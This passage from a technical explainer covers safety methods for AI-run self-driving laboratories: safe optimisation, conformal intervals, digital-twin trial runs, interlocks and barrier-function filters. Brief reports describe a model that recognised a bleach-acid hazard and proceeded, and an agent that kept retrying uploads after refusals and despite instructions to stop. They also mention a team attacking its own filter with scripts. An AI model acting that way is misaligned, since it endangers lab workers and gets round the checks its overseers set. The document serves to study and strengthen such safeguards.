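The safety rule clearly helped, but one of the three full-intensity runs that used it still ended in a shutdown. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that their configuration caused it. To save computing time, they had combined the 224 limits into one by using whichever signal was closest to its limit. This combined signal has kinks where it switches from one monitor to another, but the model assumes a smooth curve. Their other possible explanation is noise in a monitor that was close to its limit, with no margin to absorb it.

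The protection system cut the beam before the software recorded the measurement. This limited the damage but left the optimiser with no reading from its worst choices.

These numbers are small and hard to combine with results from elsewhere. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on control and robotics hardware, and describes the lack of standard benchmark problems as a significant gap. Studies also differ in what they mean by respecting a limit. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) points out that some methods only make violations less likely during the search, while SafeOpt and related methods aim to avoid them altogether.

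### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set an interval around its next prediction. It works with any model and needs no assumption about smoothness.

Suppose a laboratory keeps 99 calibration runs out of model fitting and wants prediction intervals that contain the true result 95% of the time. It computes the size of the model's error on each run, sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 4 °C. Every new prediction then gets an interval of ±4 °C. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest and falling within the interval. In general, with *n* calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the laboratory uses the error ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A less accurate model gets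 wider intervals, but they still contain the true result 95% of the time.

The 95% is an average over all runs. As Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) stress in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, it isn't guaranteed for any particular input. If 50 of 1,000 runs are dangerous, the intervals can miss all 50, contain the other 950 results and still cover exactly 95%. Rarer dangers are easier to miss. If 2% of runs overheat badly, 95% of calibration sets will contain four or fewer of them, which is too few to affect the 95th smallest error.

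A laboratory that demands higher coverage soon runs out of data, because an interval with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 calibration runs. The laboratory could instead calibrate separately for dangerous runs, but even 95% coverage would require at least 19 dangerous runs, and the laboratory would need a way to recognise such a run before starting it.

Conformal prediction can also support SafeOpt when the laboratory has to estimate the quantity that must stay within a limit instead of measuring it. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines the two, and violations stayed below the permitted rate in its tests. However, each estimate uses up part of that rate. If the user permits violations 5% of the time and the limit involves four estimates that may each be wrong 1% of the time, only 1% is left. When the intervals are too wide, the method falls back on standard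 practice, which is safe but may rule out much useful exploration.

### Thresholds, drift and hidden causes

A model that assumes gradual change misses a sudden threshold. In the heat-releasing reaction described earlier, a flask on the verge of running away still holds steady at about 34 °C, so its temperature doesn't show that it is close to exceeding the 80 °C limit. Kirschner and colleagues illustrate a milder version of this problem, in which the model assumes that results change more slowly with the settings than they do. After a single measurement, it marks an unsafe setting as safe, and the program tries it. They recommend plotting the predicted safe set so that an expert can check it before the search continues. This check works only if the expert knows roughly where the danger is.

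When laboratory conditions drift, a system's past errors no longer reliably predict its new ones. For example, calibration errors measured with a fresh bottle of reagent are a poor guide to errors in runs with an old one. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering gels, polymers and similar materials, lists drifting instruments, ageing reagents and differences between reagent lots as ordinary conditions. In these materials, processing history can also change the result, so two runs with the same recorded settings may behave differently.

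A drifting sensor is worse, because it biases the data meant to correct the model. If a thermometer starts to read 5 °C low, a reaction at 83 °C appears as 78 °C, within the limit. Each new reading then makes the model more confident in the wrong value. σ doesn't reflect this bias, so finding it takes a second instrument or a reference sample.

A hidden confounder has a similar effect. In the cooling log, a standard 95% interval for the overheating rate of uncooled batches is about 2% to 11%, far below the 34.6% expected if no batch were cooled.

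### When the optimiser chooses its own test points

Even without drift or hidden causes, ordinary conformal intervals can fail because an optimiser doesn't pick settings at random. Suppose 1,000 settings all have a true temperature of 80 °C, and the model's predictions are off by a standard deviation of 3 °C. An interval of ±6 °C covers a randomly chosen setting about 95% of the time. If the program picks the setting with the lowest prediction, it selects the model's largest underestimate. That prediction will be about 70 °C on average, so the interval will almost always miss the true temperature. A valid β in SafeOpt covers this case because the bound holds for all settings at once.

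Fannjiang and colleagues call the problem feedback covariate shift. The model is trained on past data and then used to choose where the next data are collected. Their correction gives more weight to past errors at the kinds of setting the optimiser picks more often. Suppose half the calibration runs were hot and half cool, and the optimiser now picks hot settings 90% of the time. Each hot run gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each cool run 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so an error from a hot run counts nine times as much as one from a cool run. The interval then extends to the error below which 95% of the total weight lies.

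The full method takes more computation because the optimiser's choices depend on the past data. For each past run, the program has to work out how the optimiser would have chosen if that run had been the new one, which can mean refitting the model many times. The laboratory wrote the selection procedure, however, so it can often calculate how likely each choice was.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on fluorescent proteins, using an existing dataset with the measured brightness of all 8,192 variants. They trained models on 96 to 384 of the variants, used the models to design new ones, and looked up the true brightness of each design. The intervals tend to widen as the designs move further from the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the width to decide how aggressively to search.

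Reweighting works only if the original experiments had some chance of including every setting the optimiser might pick, which is the same overlap requirement as in the cooling example. It also requires the relation between settings and results to stay the same, so it does not correct for drift.

It also covered only one round of design, while a self-driving laboratory may run hundreds. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal guarantees are possible in principle for any process that generates data, including repeated optimisation. They acknowledge that the most general version requires far too much computation to be practical, and they derive versions for specific cases that require less.

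These intervals are still valid only for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that is fixed in advance. If a program uses the intervals to choose its policy, the guarantee no longer holds. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from an older policy with a known record and caps how far a new one may depart from it. For example, if the new policy may choose any action at most three times as often as the old one, and the old one broke a limit in 1% of runs, the new one will break it in at most 3%. The method uses data from the old policy to find the loosest cap that keeps the estimated risk within the user's tolerance.

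Because of the cap, the new policy can never do something the old one had no chance of doing. This is sensible where mistakes are serious, but it excludes much of what a laboratory might want to discover. However, in tests on designing biological sequences, moderate risk control sometimes improved the search, because the program wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

The 2026 guarantee is still an average. A policy could carry no risk in nine deployments and a 50% risk in the tenth, and its average risk would be 5%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a version that limits how often the chosen policy's risk exceeds the tolerance. The new guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds exactly only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and a laboratory knows least in the early rounds. The tests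 covered decision problems, question answering and filtering medical claims, none of which involves equipment that can break.

Control engineers face the same difficulty whenever they update a controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) shows that an error threshold calibrated under one controller isn't directly valid for the next, and adds a margin to account for the change. Calculating the margin requires an upper bound on how much the new controller could increase the error, which engineers can't get from the old controller's data alone.

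### Confidence stated by language models

A language-model agent usually has no σ. An operator can ask how confident it is, but the answer is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. The paper does not measure this, and the claim is part of its case for building a different kind of model.

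In a direct test, *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models descriptions of the set-ups of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025, and asked them to predict the outcomes without searching the web. The models also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

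The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts in the relevant fields about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory that acted only on the models' top-rated predictions would therefore still be wrong about four times in five.

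When Sehwag and colleagues sorted the questions by the experts' ratings, the models did better on those the experts had called predictable. So the models answered some questions more reliably than others, but their confidence did not indicate which. Giving them relevant background facts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left their confidence roughly unchanged.

*SciPredict* tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all about a year old, and newer ones may better judge how reliable their own predictions are. Predicting the result of unpublished research is also much harder than judging whether a routine pipetting step will work, so a model's confidence might be more informative for routine steps, but the paper doesn't test that.

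A model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may still contain useful information about its reliability. A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, and those probabilities can help identify wrong answers. But they apply to single words, not to a claim such as "this mixture will stay below 80 °C", and many commercial services don't reveal them.

A laboratory can also ignore the model's stated confidence and calibrate it from outside, by recording its predictions and comparing them with measured results. Conformal prediction can turn that record into intervals for an agent's temperature forecasts, just as it does for a surrogate model. The intervals would be valid on average for the kinds of task in the record. An agent that writes a new protocol for each request often encounters other kinds of task, and its stated confidence does not reliably indicate when this happens.

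## What can a simulated trial run catch before the real one?

A language-model agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its new protocol will work, but a laboratory can test the protocol in simulation before running it on real equipment. This catches mistakes involving things the simulator represents, such as the path of a robot arm or the capacity of a well, but not mistakes that depend on physics the simulator leaves out.

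In a simulated trial run, software copies the laboratory's current state into a digital twin, runs the proposed commands on the copy, and checks every state along the way. It sends the commands to the machines only if every check passes. The intermediate states matter because a plan can cause damage even if its final state is safe. Suppose a well holds at most 360 microlitres, and a protocol adds 250 microlitres of buffer and 150 of sample, mixes them and removes 200. A check of only the final volume, 200 microlitres, would miss the 40 microlitres that overflowed before the removal.

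### Bookkeeping for the bench

The gate in VERID, Google's software for laboratory robots, works mainly by keeping accounts. Its twin records where every item stands, what each well contains and how high the liquid reaches, which tips are used up and which plates have lids on. Before each block of commands, VERID clones this record and runs the commands on the clone, skipping quickly through incubations. Delley and colleagues list the errors it can catch this way:

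- drawing liquid from an empty well
- pipetting into a plate with its lid on
- overfilling a well
- running out of tips or reagent
- lowering eight tips that span 72.0 mm into a trough 71.2 mm long.

All of these can be valid code. A command to draw 50 microlitres from well C3 may work in the morning and suck up air in the afternoon, so checking the code alone would not find the problem.

The twin also helps with planning. In the dye-stock test, each trough held 15.7 millilitres and the agent needed to end up with 12. That left room to dilute the dye by a factor of only about 1.3, less than the uncertainty in its strength. The agent therefore planned to measure the concentration and remove some liquid before diluting.

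The bench can change between the trial run and the real one, so VERID repeats the check when the agent dispatches the commands. The repeated check can catch only changes that have been recorded in the twin. If someone borrows a bottle and no sensor or person updates the twin, both checks will pass.

VERID's gate did not stop the protocols that left dye on the floor of the wells or on the inside of the tips, because its digital twin does not model either effect. Such errors also make the recorded volumes wrong. Some wells received about 16.9 microlitres of dye instead of 12, but a record that assumes exact transfers would still show 12, and the next trial run would start from that figure. The gate can also apply rules about incompatible chemicals, but the tests used food colouring and water, so there were no dangerous combinations to reject.

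### What a database can undo

*Safe-SDL* makes the trial run part of a longer protocol called CRUTD, after its phases Create, Read, Undergo, Test and Do. The paper's example of an AI planner that wants to add a whole dose of catalyst at once would go through it as follows:

1. **Create:** The planner submits the request, and the system logs it together with the planner's reasoning.
2. **Read:** The system locks the equipment so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
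3. **Undergo:** The digital twin simulates the whole path from the current state to the target.
4. **Test:** The system compares that path with the safety limits, allowing for uncertainty in the simulation's parameters. The predicted 300 °C fails, so the system rejects the request and prompts the planner to add the catalyst more slowly.
5. **Do:** Once a revised request passes, the machines carry it out. The software aborts if the sensor readings depart too far from the simulated path.
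6. **Confirm:** The system checks that the result matches the target and releases the locks.

After a failure, the system aborts, which *Safe-SDL* describes as a rollback with a log entry. "Rollback" is a database term. If the power fails after a bank transfer has subtracted money from one account but before it has added it to another, the database restores the first balance. Database engineers call this property atomicity, meaning that either the whole operation happens or none of it does.

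CRUTD also has this property, but only until the end of the Test phase, because until then the commands have changed only a copy. If a pump fails halfway through an addition in the Do phase, half the reagent is already in the flask, and no command can take it out. The system can cool the flask, dilute the mixture or throw it away, but each is a new physical step with its own risks, and some need preparation. For example, diluting a runaway mixture requires having enough solvent ready and room for it in the vessel.

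Adding the catalyst over thirty minutes, as proposed, keeps the temperature down and means that an abort can still do some good. Stopping after ten minutes leaves a third of the catalyst in the flask, whereas stopping after a single large injection achieves nothing because all of it is already there. Even a third can do harm, because the reaction doesn't consume its catalyst and will continue at a slower pace. A useful trial run should therefore include interruptions, such as a pump that stops after ten minutes or a stirrer that fails after twenty. *Safe-SDL* says the twin should model possible failures but gives no procedure for choosing them.

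Locks also work less well on a flask than on a database entry, because the flask's contents continue to cool, evaporate and react while it is locked. If a detailed simulation takes an hour, the snapshot from the Read phase may be out of date.

### How often simulated success carries over

In *MATTERIX*, Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for chemistry laboratories that covers robots, liquids, powders, heat and simple reactions, and tried its workflows on real equipment. A robot arm placed a beaker on a heating plate correctly in 9 of 12 attempts and poured water successfully in 9 of 10. Most of the failures involved misjudged positions. In one further case, the real pour succeeded but the simulated one failed, because the simulated table was the wrong size and the beaker fell off it.

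The real pours averaged 59.6 millilitres, close to the simulated 61.3, but they varied almost twice as much (±7.9 against ±4.4). A simulation used to decide whether a real run goes ahead needs to match the spread as well as the average. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the amounts follow a bell curve, a 70-millilitre vessel would overflow in about 2% of simulated pours and 9% of real ones.

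The simulated chemistry was less accurate. The oxidation of iodide by hydrogen peroxide ran faster in the simulator than in the beaker. In another simulation, ethanol reacts with hydroiodic acid only while the solution is between 30 and 70 °C, a range that the user enters to keep the model within realistic conditions. A real mixture would keep reacting above 70 °C, usually faster. A pre-run check based on this model would therefore show the reaction ending at the temperature where a runaway might begin. The simulator also leaves out gases, so it can't predict pressure from gas that a reaction gives off.

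More measurements come from robotics, mostly from arms that handle household objects. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran the same five control programs in a digital twin and on a real low-cost arm. The success rates in the twin put the programs in the right order but were all too high, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between programs, but a gate that decides whether a real run goes ahead must judge individual runs. With a 31-point gap, at least 31 of every 100 runs would succeed in simulation and fail on the real arm.

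Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, had agents rebuild real workspaces from video and write control programs in the simulated copies. On real robots, the programs succeeded 80% as often as in simulation. Tasks that depend on close contact can transfer much worse. *CoRMA* (2026) tested an existing method, FORGE, that was almost perfect at meshing gears and inserting pegs in simulation but failed most of the time on hardware. There are also large errors in the opposite direction, as *X2Real* (2026) and *F4R* (2026) report:

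| Task | Source | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | *CoRMA* | Near-perfect | 12.5% |
| Meshing gears | *CoRMA* | Near-perfect | 25.0% |
| Picking fruit, after 10 demonstrations | *F4R* | 25% | 20% |
| Putting a spoon in a bowl | *X2Real* | 80% | 100% |
| Hanging a cup, after 50 demonstrations | *F4R* | 20% | 80% |
| Putting glasses on a shelf | *X2Real* | 0% | 70% |

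A gate based on the cup simulation would usually block a program that works four times in five. That is safe, but people who keep seeing it reject good plans may start to override it. Similar success rates also don't guarantee similar behaviour. In the spoon task, the program succeeded in both settings but moved the gripper differently, which would matter near glassware.

A simulator's accuracy in one setting is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents that act in the physical world, notes that the developers of the SIMPLER simulator reported strong agreement with real robots. Hickok cites a later study with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER's ranking of five control programs agreed only weakly with their real-world ranking. Accuracy also depends on how carefully the simulation is built. For one two-armed robot, a carefully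 built reconstruction had an average error of about 7 points, compared with 17.5 for one made with a default recipe.

### Narrowing the gap

Engineers can run a plan in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different friction, volumes or heat loss, and approve it only if it works in nearly all of them. The team behind the TCV tokamak controller varied its simulated plasmas for a similar reason. In the earlier heat-releasing reaction, the flask loses 2 watts per litre per degree, just above the 1.88 it needs to stay stable, so a single simulation with that value shows no problem. But if the laboratory knows the heat loss only to within 10%, and any value from 1.8 to 2.2 is equally likely, the reaction runs away in about a fifth of the simulations.

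Someone has to choose what to vary in the simulation and by how much, and varying it cannot reveal a reaction that is missing from the model, like the second reaction at T2 Laboratories. Many simulated runs can also create false confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3%, but that limit applies only to the simulator.

A laboratory has to pair some simulated runs with real ones to learn about the real failure rate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method, SureSim, that combines many simulated trials with a few such pairs. The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between paired outcomes. By a standard statistical result, unlimited simulated runs reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of what the real trials alone would give. With that many simulated runs, 20 real trials give the precision of about 105 at a correlation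 of 0.9, but only about 22 at 0.3. In SureSim's low-correlation test, the simulated trials added no precision.

Matching a simulation's detail to the danger of each step saves computing time. *Safe-SDL* recommends simple models of motion and heat, which run in under a second, for routine steps, and detailed models of fluid flow and reaction rates for dangerous ones. This requires knowing in advance which steps are dangerous. For new reactions, the paper advises cautious assumptions about heat release until someone has measured it.

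The twin remains useful after the machines start, because software can compare its predictions with sensor readings. Suppose a laboratory moves the heat-releasing reaction to the vessel ten times wider but keeps a twin based on the flask. After 54 minutes the mixture reaches 30 °C. A fixed alarm would not go off, since flasks reach that temperature in normal use. But the twin predicts only about 25 °C, because a flask warms more slowly. Even though the twin models the wrong vessel, the 5 °C gap reveals the problem about 49 minutes before the mixture reaches 60 °C.

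The faster a process runs, the less time there is to stop it. Bai and colleagues simulated a gripper that runs into a drawer at 1 mm per second, with each millimetre adding 20 newtons of force. Their software requests a stop when the force has changed by 3 newtons, but stopping takes 0.2 seconds, during which the force rises by another 4 newtons. It reaches 7.0 newtons, compared with 20.1 after one second without the safeguard. At three times the speed, the force would rise by 12 newtons during the stop. If a whole dose of catalyst has gone in at once, even an immediate alarm can't prevent the reaction.

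A difference between prediction and measurement may also come from a failing sensor, and *Safe-SDL* suggests restricting operations until someone finds the cause. Without a suitable sensor, there is no measurement to compare with the prediction. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so their agent could not tell success from failure.

### A laboratory that builds its own twin

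Darvish and colleagues say that the effort of building virtual laboratories is one of the main obstacles to using them in chemistry. In November 2026, Bai and colleagues presented a University of Toronto system in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds the virtual laboratory. People supply photographs of the real laboratory, any equipment model numbers they have, and the interfaces that software uses to control each device.

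The agent looks for existing 3D models of the equipment. If it finds none, it builds an approximate model, including doors and other moving parts, from manuals and photographs. It then arranges the models in a virtual room, moves a camera on the robot's wrist to several positions, and shifts the virtual equipment until the rendered views match the camera's images. The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, and the agent selects between them by the address it sends each command to.

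For the quantum-dot experiment, the agent wrote a pipetting protocol of 236 commands and ran it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version. The system recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and was set to reject any altered version. This prevents the robot from running a different protocol from the one tested, which a trial run alone would not do.

Carrying objects and finding their approximate positions often transferred directly from the simulated twin to the real robot, but grasping and inserting them to within a millimetre did not, so the agent had to refine those movements with cameras and force sensors.

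The twin caught one of two problems with the drawer of a chromatography instrument. It showed that a fully opened gripper would hit the drawer's front panel, so the agent opened the gripper only slightly to release a plate. It missed a problem with the agent's first plan for opening the drawer, which was to pull it with magnets. On the real instrument the magnets let go too early, so the agent hooked a finger of the gripper behind the panel instead. The twin included the panel's shape but not the magnets' grip under load, which had to be learned from the real drawer.

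The system checks for collisions when it plans a movement, but the program that carries out the movement checks only the joints' positions, speeds and accelerations. If someone puts a bottle in the path after planning, the robot may not detect it until the force sensors register contact. Bai and colleagues state that the collision checks cover only the geometry in the twin and that chemical hazards need other checks.

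### Does the simulator supply the missing causal knowledge?

If learned models lack causal knowledge, a simulator can supply it for the mechanisms that people have written into the simulator. It calculates what happens when someone sets a variable, as the do-operator requires, even for settings that don't appear in any log.

The Toronto team's model of liquid moving through a flow reactor is a good example. It assumes that liquid passing one sensor reaches the next when the pump has displaced the volume of tubing between them:

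∫ *q*(*t*) d*t* = *D*,

where *q* is the pump rate and *D* is that volume. The agent measured *D* for the reactor in five calibration runs and got about 3,923 microlitres. At 0.78 millilitres per minute, the liquid should therefore take about 302 seconds. For twelve later passages lasting 5 to 10 minutes, the prediction was right to within 1.4 seconds. When the agent paused the pump for 45 seconds while liquid was leaving the reactor, the liquid took 94.5 seconds to pass the outlet, against a predicted 94.6. None of the calibration runs had included a pause. A model that had only learned typical travel times would have had no basis for this prediction, but the equation covers a pause as easily as any other pump rate.

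The agent also built a more detailed model that included gas compression and flow resistance. Both models had an average error of about 1.8 microlitres, so it used the simpler one. The equation assumes that each portion of liquid stays in one piece. In a series of ten real reactions, one portion broke up, and the team left it out of the comparison.

Delley and colleagues argue that a twin with known geometry and conservation of volume makes learning easier, because an agent has to learn only what the twin leaves out, such as the film of dye in the pipette tips. The argument is persuasive for efficiency but weaker for safety, because what the twin leaves out may be the most dangerous part of the process, as the unknown reaction was at T2.

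The argument fails for a simulator trained on the same data as the system it checks. Suppose a laboratory fits both a planner and a digital twin to the cooling log without the vigour data. Both learn that uncooled batches rarely overheat, so the planner proposes to stop using ice and the twin predicts that this is safe. If 5% of the planner's plans are dangerous and an independent check misses a tenth of them, 0.5% of all plans are dangerous and still pass. If the check shares all of the planner's errors, that figure remains 5%.

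Some learned simulators predict well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a reported correlation of 0.989 between real outcomes and the results from RoboWorld, which generates video of what a robot would do and has another model judge it. But Hickok cites evidence that released models of this kind often predict success for attempts that actually failed, which is the error a trial run is meant to catch. The developers of the tearing controller at DIII-D also trained it with a learned predictor, but they then tested it on the real plasma. A learned simulator is more useful as a check if it is trained on different data from the controller, preferably from experiments that deliberately varied the relevant settings.

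A simulator with correct physics can still share the planner's errors if the same language model sets it up. The Toronto team used GPT-6 Astra both to write workflows and to build the digital twin that tests them, so the same false assumption about a device could end up in both. Camera images and force readings can correct the twin's geometry, but a photograph doesn't show how much heat a mixture will release. That figure should come from a measurement or from a source other than the model that wrote the plan.

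## What can limits enforced outside the model guarantee?

A limit enforced outside the model can guarantee that no command breaking a stated rule reaches the machine, whatever reasoning produced the command. The guarantee covers only rules that someone has stated, and it depends on working sensors and, for more elaborate limits, a correct causal model of the equipment.

Limits of this kind are much older than AI. A microwave oven switches off when its door opens, whatever the reason for opening it. An enforced rule against mixing bleach and acid would have stopped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which recognised the danger and went ahead. It would also have stopped a model that had missed the danger. Such limits are therefore useful even while nobody knows how much causal understanding a model has.

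### Interlocks and reviewed drivers

The simplest interlocks need no computer. A thermal fuse in a hotplate melts at a set temperature and cuts the power, and no software can override it. The protection system at the Paul Scherrer Institute did the same job on a much larger machine when it cut the proton beam during the optimiser tests.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent operated a machine that makes X-ray mirrors from thin layers of ruthenium and carbon. A separate controller ran the vacuum system, and the agent's computer could read that controller's state but not command it. The agent's access key let it submit recipes but not operate individual devices. The interlocks in the control software applied to the agent's commands just as they did to an operator's button presses. Nobody deliberately tried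 to defeat these protections. Another team did attack its own filter for a quantum-computing platform, using 1,932 scripts, and found ways around one stage.

A driver can also limit what an agent may request. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which engineers write and review a fixed set of commands for each instrument. The agent can call those commands but can't rewrite them during a run. Before a command reaches the instrument, the software checks that the command exists, that no input is missing and that every value is in the allowed range. Ren and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that every possible command is safe. Drivers under the Model Hardware Standard also enforce stated safety limits. Anthropic and its partners are still developing safety evaluations for the standard.

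Range checks catch impossible values but not possible ones that are wrong. In a flow-chemistry experiment that Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *La Agente Óptima*, an instrument rejected a measuring time of 1.64 seconds because it wasn't on the list of permitted values. The agent changed it to 1.6, which was on the list. But 1.64 was correct for the intended fluorine measurement. The agent had not specified the type of measurement, so the instrument had defaulted to one for hydrogen. If a human operator hadn't noticed, the new request would probably have passed the check and produced a useless measurement.

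*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such checks stopped an agent. The agent chose which samples to measure on a chemical analyser, within limits on the method, the number of injections and the permitted samples. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One came before a researcher had enabled the agent, and the others involved duplicates, a full queue or an instrument already in use. The experiment didn't test the check for unapproved methods, because the agent never requested one, and it didn't test the emergency stop.

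About 20 minutes after approving the experiment, one of the researchers wanted to raise its limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no function for this, so the team wrote the new number directly into the database, without the approval step. The change was harmless, but unless a laboratory protects the database, someone could make a harmful change the same way.

Agents tend to try something else after a refusal. Penkov and colleagues' agent kept checking whether it could upload again after three refusals, despite instructions to stop. Retries make any imperfect check more likely to fail. If a check misses 5% of dangerous commands and an agent submits ten different versions of a dangerous plan, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the misses are independent.

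### Rules that cover several devices

A robot arm's own software may stop it from hitting the floor but not from hitting another arm. In the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, programmers have broken a dosing device's glass door by forgetting the command to open it, even though each device stayed within its own limits.

Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, wrote 11 general rules for such interactions and four specific to the Hein Lab. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed. RABIT keeps a record of every door, container and gripper and handles each command as follows:

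1. It checks whether the current state permits the command.
2. For an arm movement, it checks the target for obstacles, or the whole path if a simulator is available.
3. It works out what the state should be afterwards and lets the command run.
4. It reads the devices' actual state and stops the experiment if the two differ.

To test RABIT, a colleague played an inexperienced programmer and planted 16 bugs. RABIT caught 8 (50%) at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 (81%) once they added the simulator. It never raised a false alarm, which matters because another laboratory at the university had stopped using its safety sensors partly over false alarms. However, the team made the modifications after seeing which bugs RABIT had missed, so the initial 50% is probably a better guide to how it would do on new bugs.

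RABIT missed a bug that made the arm carry on without picking up a vial. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so RABIT could not detect that it was empty. Rules also depend on the description of the laboratory. A researcher needed about three hours to enter the details of one set-up, and the team spent another four correcting them. One position had the wrong plus or minus sign, an error that would make a checker enforce a limit in the wrong place.

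*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate existing laboratory rules, from manuals and chemical labels, into checks. Given a rule about hydrochloric acid that includes "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", the system extracts the two substances, the actions to watch (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to test and the response, which is to block the action. Ordinary code then applies the check, so the language model doesn't decide anything while the robot is working.

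Fine-tuning the language model, along with other improvements, reduced unsafe events in simulation from 39.5% to 23.8% on rules from sources the model had not trained on. The robots had a guard in both cases, so the drop measures the benefit of better translation. A more direct test of the guard used a poorly trained robot pouring liquid in a scenario designed to go wrong. The guard cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%.

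Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 dangerous and 30 safe scenarios:

| How the rules became checks | Dangerous scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct answers supplied by people | 54 | 4 |

The language model's errors account for 13 of the system's 29 misses. The system missed the other 16 even with correct answers, because it had no type of check for them. For example, it had no check that tracked the heat from a reaction, which is among the most serious hazards in chemistry. All of these tests were run in simulation.

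### From a list of limits to a filter

An operating domain is the set of conditions under which a system may act on its own. The term comes from self-driving cars, which might be allowed to drive themselves only on motorways in dry weather. *Safe-SDL* defines the domain mathematically. It combines temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks into a state *x* and writes each limit as a function that must not exceed zero. For a limit of 80 °C, the function is *T* − 80. The domain is the set of states that satisfy every limit. The limits that Delley and colleagues build into VERID's digital twin, which include maximum stirring speeds, work this way.

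A system that is inside its permitted domain now may still be about to leave it. A robot arm one centimetre from a wall satisfies its position limit even if it is moving too fast to stop in time. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach a boundary.

Take a heated vessel (the numbers are invented) whose temperature changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − 20) + *u*,

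in °C per minute. The first term is the heat that the vessel loses to a room at 20 °C, and *u* is the heating that the controller requests. The limit is 80 °C, so the safety margin is *h* = 80 − *T*. The barrier condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

which means that the margin may shrink only in proportion to its size. With γ = 0.5 per minute, the vessel may warm at up to 5 °C a minute when it is 10 °C below the limit, at up to 1 °C a minute when it is 2 °C below, and not at all at the limit. Since the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, the condition becomes

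−0.1(*T* − 20) + *u* ≤ 0.5(80 − *T*), or *u* ≤ 0.1(*T* − 20) + 0.5(80 − *T*).

At 76 °C, this allows *u* up to 5.6 + 2 = 7.6. If an AI planner requests 12, the filter lowers the request to 7.6, the smallest change that meets the limit, and the vessel warms at 2 °C a minute instead of 6.4. The gap to 80 °C then halves every 1.4 minutes and never reaches zero, whereas without the filter the vessel would pass 80 °C in about 39 seconds. Below 65 °C, the filter would not change the request for 12.

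If the equation is right, this holds for any sequence of requests, including random or malicious ones. The filter must also act continuously. If it recalculated only every three minutes, a setting of 7.6 chosen at 76 °C would heat the vessel to about 81 °C before the next check. The controller must also have enough influence over the temperature. If a known reaction were adding 10 °C a minute at 76 °C, the filter would have to set *u* to −2.4 or lower, which is impossible for a vessel with a heater but no cooling.

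### A reaction the filter doesn't know about

Now suppose that a reaction in the vessel adds 5 °C a minute and nobody has included it in the equation. The planner still requests 12, and the filter still applies its formula:

| Temperature | Heating the filter allows | Change the filter expects (°C per minute) | Actual change (°C per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 10 | +5 | +10 |
| 76 °C | 7.6 | +2 | +7 |
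| 80 °C | 6 | 0 | +5 |
| 85 °C | 4 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 90 °C | 2 | −5 | 0 |

The vessel passes the limit about 40 seconds after it reaches 76 °C and settles at 90 °C, ten degrees above the limit. The thermometer is correct throughout, and the filter works as designed. The heater is still on at 90 °C because the filter's equation predicts that the vessel will cool quickly anyway.

A constant error of *d* in the assumed heating rate moves the resting point *d*/γ above the limit, here 5/0.5 = 10 °C. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that with barrier functions of this type, a model error can push the system across the boundary. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows that if the error is bounded, the system stays within a larger set, whose size depends on the bound. For this vessel, the larger set extends to 90 °C.

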